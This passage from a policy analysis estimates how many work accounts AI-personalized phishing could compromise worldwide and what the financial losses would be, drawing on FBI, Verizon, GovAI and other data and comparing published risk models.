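The last column can't exceed 860,000, however many messages the attacker sends, because the other 140,000 people have phishing-resistant login. The larger figures are probably too high, because some people are much less susceptible than others and a security team would notice daily phishing.

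If persuasion is perfect, the first message works on everyone without protection, so repeating it gains nothing from them. Repetition could still open more of the protected accounts, depending on what the 0.1% failure rate means. If it means that one account in a thousand has a faulty setup, the total stays at 11,000. If each attack has an independent 0.1% chance of success, monthly attacks would raise the total to about 22,000 accounts in a year.

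### The world's work accounts

Official statistics cover internet users, not employees with a login. The United Nations agency for telecommunications estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, are online (ITU, 2026). That figure includes children, retired people and many workers whose jobs don't involve a computer.

Microsoft's data give a better starting point. Dividing Meyer and colleagues' estimate of compromised accounts by the risk per account implies about 1.46 billion work accounts in 2022. This count is also imperfect, because it covers a single login provider and includes accounts that organizations gave to customers as well as staff. Some people also have several accounts, and some accounts are no longer used.

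| Case | Accounts opened out of 1.46 billion |
|---|---|
| One generic message each, 2022 attackers | 1.3 million |
| One personalized message each, attackers relay codes | 9.3 million |
| A personalized message every month for a year, attackers relay codes | 107 million |
| Perfect persuasion, today's phishing-resistant coverage | 1.26 billion |
| Perfect persuasion, 99% coverage | 16 million |

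At the persuasion rates measured so far, a worldwide campaign might therefore gain access to between one million and 100 million work accounts a year. Cost doesn't narrow this range much. At three cents each, one personalized message to every account would cost about $44 million to prepare, and a year of monthly messages about $530 million. A year's messages would be a large expense for a criminal group, but only about $5 per compromised account at the top of the range.

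The range could also shift as attackers reach new people. The number of internet users grew by only about 3% in the past year, but *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute, UNICRI, points out that AI translation lets criminals cheaply target people in new countries with impersonations that are credible in the local culture. If the same rates applied to all 6.3 billion people online, every figure in the table would be about four times as high, although most of the added accounts would be personal.

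The number of accounts actually compromised falls within the range. Meyer and colleagues estimated that attackers got into about 7.1 million accounts in five months of 2022, equivalent to 17 million a year, or 14 to 20 million allowing for sampling error. By sending one generic message a month to every account, attackers would have got into about 15 million. The match is partly coincidence, because attackers also got into many accounts with guessed or leaked passwords, but it suggests that the range is roughly right.

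In the last row, with 99% coverage and equally strong recovery, a perfectly persuasive attacker could open 16 million accounts in total, about as many as ordinary attackers opened in 2022.

### Why accounts don't convert into money

Multiplying the number of accounts by an average loss would probably overstate the global yield. The average business email compromise complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved $123,000, and a loss of that size on each of 17 million accounts would total $2.1 trillion a year.

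*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the AI policy research organization GovAI, puts the cost of all cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals' direct losses make up about $200 billion, businesses' losses and response costs another $200 billion, and extra spending on defense the remaining $100 billion. The business and individual figures come from a British and an American survey scaled up to the world. The total leaves out stolen trade secrets, lost revenue and damage to reputation.

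The FBI's average is misleading here because it covers only people who lost money and reported it, while most stolen logins never lead to a large loss. Scaling up the FBI's totals is little better, because Lukosiute and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on the share of losses assumed to be reported. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, mostly reported by Americans. If losses elsewhere are proportional to national income, the world lost about $631 billion assuming 10% of losses reach the FBI, or about $70 billion assuming 90% do. The higher figure also assumes that unreported losses are as large on average as reported ones, although people are probably more likely to report larger losses.

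The FBI recorded $364 million in losses from data breaches at businesses in 2024, and a brochure from its complaint center, IC3, lists $435 million for data breaches in 2025. It is also unclear what these losses include, since a data breach involves no obvious transfer of money. They may be ransoms or something else.

Few stolen logins lead to a recorded breach. About 7,000 of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report began with phishing, pretexting or stolen credentials. Even if each involved a hundred accounts, the total would be 700,000, or 4% of the 17 million. Verizon's contributors see only some of the world's breaches, but that alone can't explain so large a gap.

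Valuing each account at $700, the usual asking price for a stolen login, instead of at the average loss would make the 107 million accounts in the monthly case worth $75 billion, about 90 times what ransomware groups received in 2025. Criminals could never sell that many at that price. Too few buyers can negotiate with victims and launder the proceeds, so the price would collapse. The value of an average account, *v* in the yield formula, therefore falls as the number of opened accounts rises. Something similar has already happened with ransomware, where claimed attacks rose 50% in 2025 but revenue stayed about the same.

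The FBI has also begun to count losses that victims attribute to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports nearly $893 million in such losses from 22,364 complaints in 2025. That is about 4% of the total losses reported in Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts losses from AI-generated emails and cloned voices in business email compromise at just over $30 million, or 1% of the losses from that crime. The FBI warns that these figures may be too low, and they almost certainly are for email, because victims can rarely tell whether software wrote a message.

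### If attackers switch to software flaws

Stronger logins don't stop attackers from breaking in through software flaws, which requires no persuasion. If stronger logins and recovery ended every break-in that begins with phishing, pretexting or a stolen credential, they would remove at most 35% of the breaches in Verizon's data. If a share *s* of those attackers broke in through a software flaw instead, that maximum would fall to 35% × (1 − s), or 17.5% if half of them switched.

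The potential gain also varies by industry. Phishing and stolen credentials together start 35% of breaches in finance and 30% in education, but only 24% in manufacturing, where software flaws start 38%.

Switching has become easier because organizations are falling behind on fixing security flaws. In 2025, they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already exploited by attackers, down from 38% the year before. The median organization had 50% more of these flaws to fix, and the median time to fully fix them rose from 32 to 43 days.

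*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), a forecast for 2026 to 2028, expects many criminals to use services that adapt publicly known exploits and guide users through the next steps. Such a service would let a phishing gang change methods without learning new skills, which suggests that *s* could be high.

In the past year, software flaws replaced stolen credentials as the most common way into organizations. Attackers may be switching methods, but more flaws and slower repairs could explain the change just as well. Either way, the number of accounts that phishing can open is a poor estimate of how many organizations attackers can enter. Hardening logins reduces the number of vulnerable accounts much more than the number of vulnerable organizations.

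### If a few accounts hold most of the value

The estimate gives every account equal weight. Suppose instead that 1% of accounts hold 78% of the value, the concentration that Florêncio and Herley calculated for victims' losses. If employers gave phishing-resistant login to a random 14% of accounts, 86% of the value would remain exposed, but only about 19% would if the 14% included the most valuable 1%. An attacker who relayed codes could open the same number of accounts in both cases.

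The same concentration helps an attacker who knows whom to target. The top 1% of 1.46 billion accounts is about 15 million, so sending personalized messages to all of them would cost less than $500,000. A single account at a supplier can be even more valuable because it may give access to hundreds of organizations.

The estimate therefore depends on whether the most valuable accounts are also the best protected. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the companies most lucrative to attack can also afford the best security, while many small and medium-sized companies can't. It adds that AI may widen the gap. For the first two months after Anthropic released its Mythos model, only about 50 critical-infrastructure organizations could use it, and the later expansion to about 200 went largely to multinational companies.

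If that pattern holds, automated attacks would compromise many accounts at small companies and yield little money from each. The successful extortion of large law firms shows that the pattern doesn't always hold.

### If many attacks happen at once

An annual total also hides how close together the attacks come. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country's incident responders can handle 1,000 cases a week and normally get 800. If a burst brings *B* extra cases, the time needed to clear them is

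B / (capacity − normal cases)

A burst of 10,000 extra cases would take 50 weeks to clear. If responders normally got only 500 cases a week, clearing the burst would take 20 weeks. If automation raised the normal number above 1,000 a week, the backlog would never clear.

Delays like these make each stolen account more valuable. Under a daily limit on exports, for example, an attacker gets ten times as many records from the same accounts if the response takes ten days instead of one.

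Software flaws are being repaired more slowly, which may be an early sign of overload, but these repairs are routine maintenance, not emergency work. If each of the 9.3 million accounts in the single-message case took an hour to investigate, 35,000 people, as many as Microsoft's full-time security engineers, would need almost seven weeks. Resetting the accounts would be much faster, because a login provider can end millions of sessions automatically, but there would be too few people to work out what the attackers had copied or changed.

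Criminals who want money have little reason to attack everyone at once, since they couldn't negotiate with so many victims, but attackers who want to cause disruption don't need to negotiate. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that a ransomware campaign against Costa Rica's government in 2022 led the country to declare a national emergency. It also cites the International Monetary Fund's finding that the size of extreme cyber losses had quadrupled since 2017.

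Still, no single incident has come close to the yearly total. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a high estimate of $10 billion for WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked computers around the world in 2017. That is 2% of their figure for annual losses. According to a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, described on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Exhausted responders are a reason to expect occasional years far worse than the average, but past incidents can't show how much worse.

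### Published models and forecasts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed model of how AI changes cybercrime losses. The model covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. For each, it multiplies together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Estimators then judged how AI of a given ability would change each factor.

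With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine cases. They rose most in amateur phishing, where someone with up to $1,000 and a few days researches a small or medium-sized business, phishes an employee and changes the bank details on a genuine invoice.

The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. Nine human experts, out of 43 invited, estimated only one of the nine cases, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, including phishing, a language model played five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware case, which the model also estimated, the humans' increase in total losses was in places more than ten times the model's. The estimate of AI's effect on phishing is also based on two tests of hacking skill that don't measure persuasion. Murray and colleagues call their results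 illustrative, not a forecast. The Braunschweig experiment is better evidence for this step because it measured what real employees did.

Other models differ mainly in what they assume about the number of attacks and about defenders.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the extra attacks AI makes possible as a fraction of the current number of attacks. It acknowledges that this estimate may be too low if the number of attacks comes to depend on AI's capabilities rather than on the number of criminals. It also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, which raises the estimate.

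| Model | Number of attacks | Defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukosiute and colleagues | Any percentage increase on today's losses | May offset some or all of the harm | A 20% increase adds $100 billion a year |
| Murray and colleagues | Judged separately for each kind of attack | No improvement | Losses rise in seven of nine cases |
| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | Today's number plus a fraction | No help from AI | Harm before any defensive gains |
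| *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* | Grows as criminals use ready-made services | AI improves detection and repair | Faster versions of known attacks by 2028 |

The main disagreement is over what limits the number of attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that skilled labor has been the main limit and that AI is removing it. In the model by Murray and colleagues, attempts per attacker were never the main cause of a change in losses, because the estimators expected criminals to run short of infrastructure and to risk arrest. The number of people also limits how many accounts phishing can compromise. Ten times as many messages as in the monthly case would compromise only about seven times as many accounts, even if every message had the same chance of success.

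The GovAI baseline gives a rough upper estimate of how much personalization would add to phishing losses, though none of these models predicts how much money automated phishing will bring in. If phishing accounts for the same share of businesses' cybercrime costs as it does of breaches, 16%, it costs them about $32 billion a year. In Braunschweig, personalized messages drew about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones sent to comparable people. If all phishing today were generic, and losses grew in proportion to clicks, personalizing it would add about $26 billion a year, or 5% of the cost of all cybercrime. The true increase would probably be smaller, because some phishing is already personalized and losses have grown more slowly than attacks.

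Loss statistics couldn't confirm an increase of that size, because the confidence interval around the $500 billion baseline is $900 billion wide. Even an extra $100 billion would not show up clearly. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in how many people fraud operations employ.
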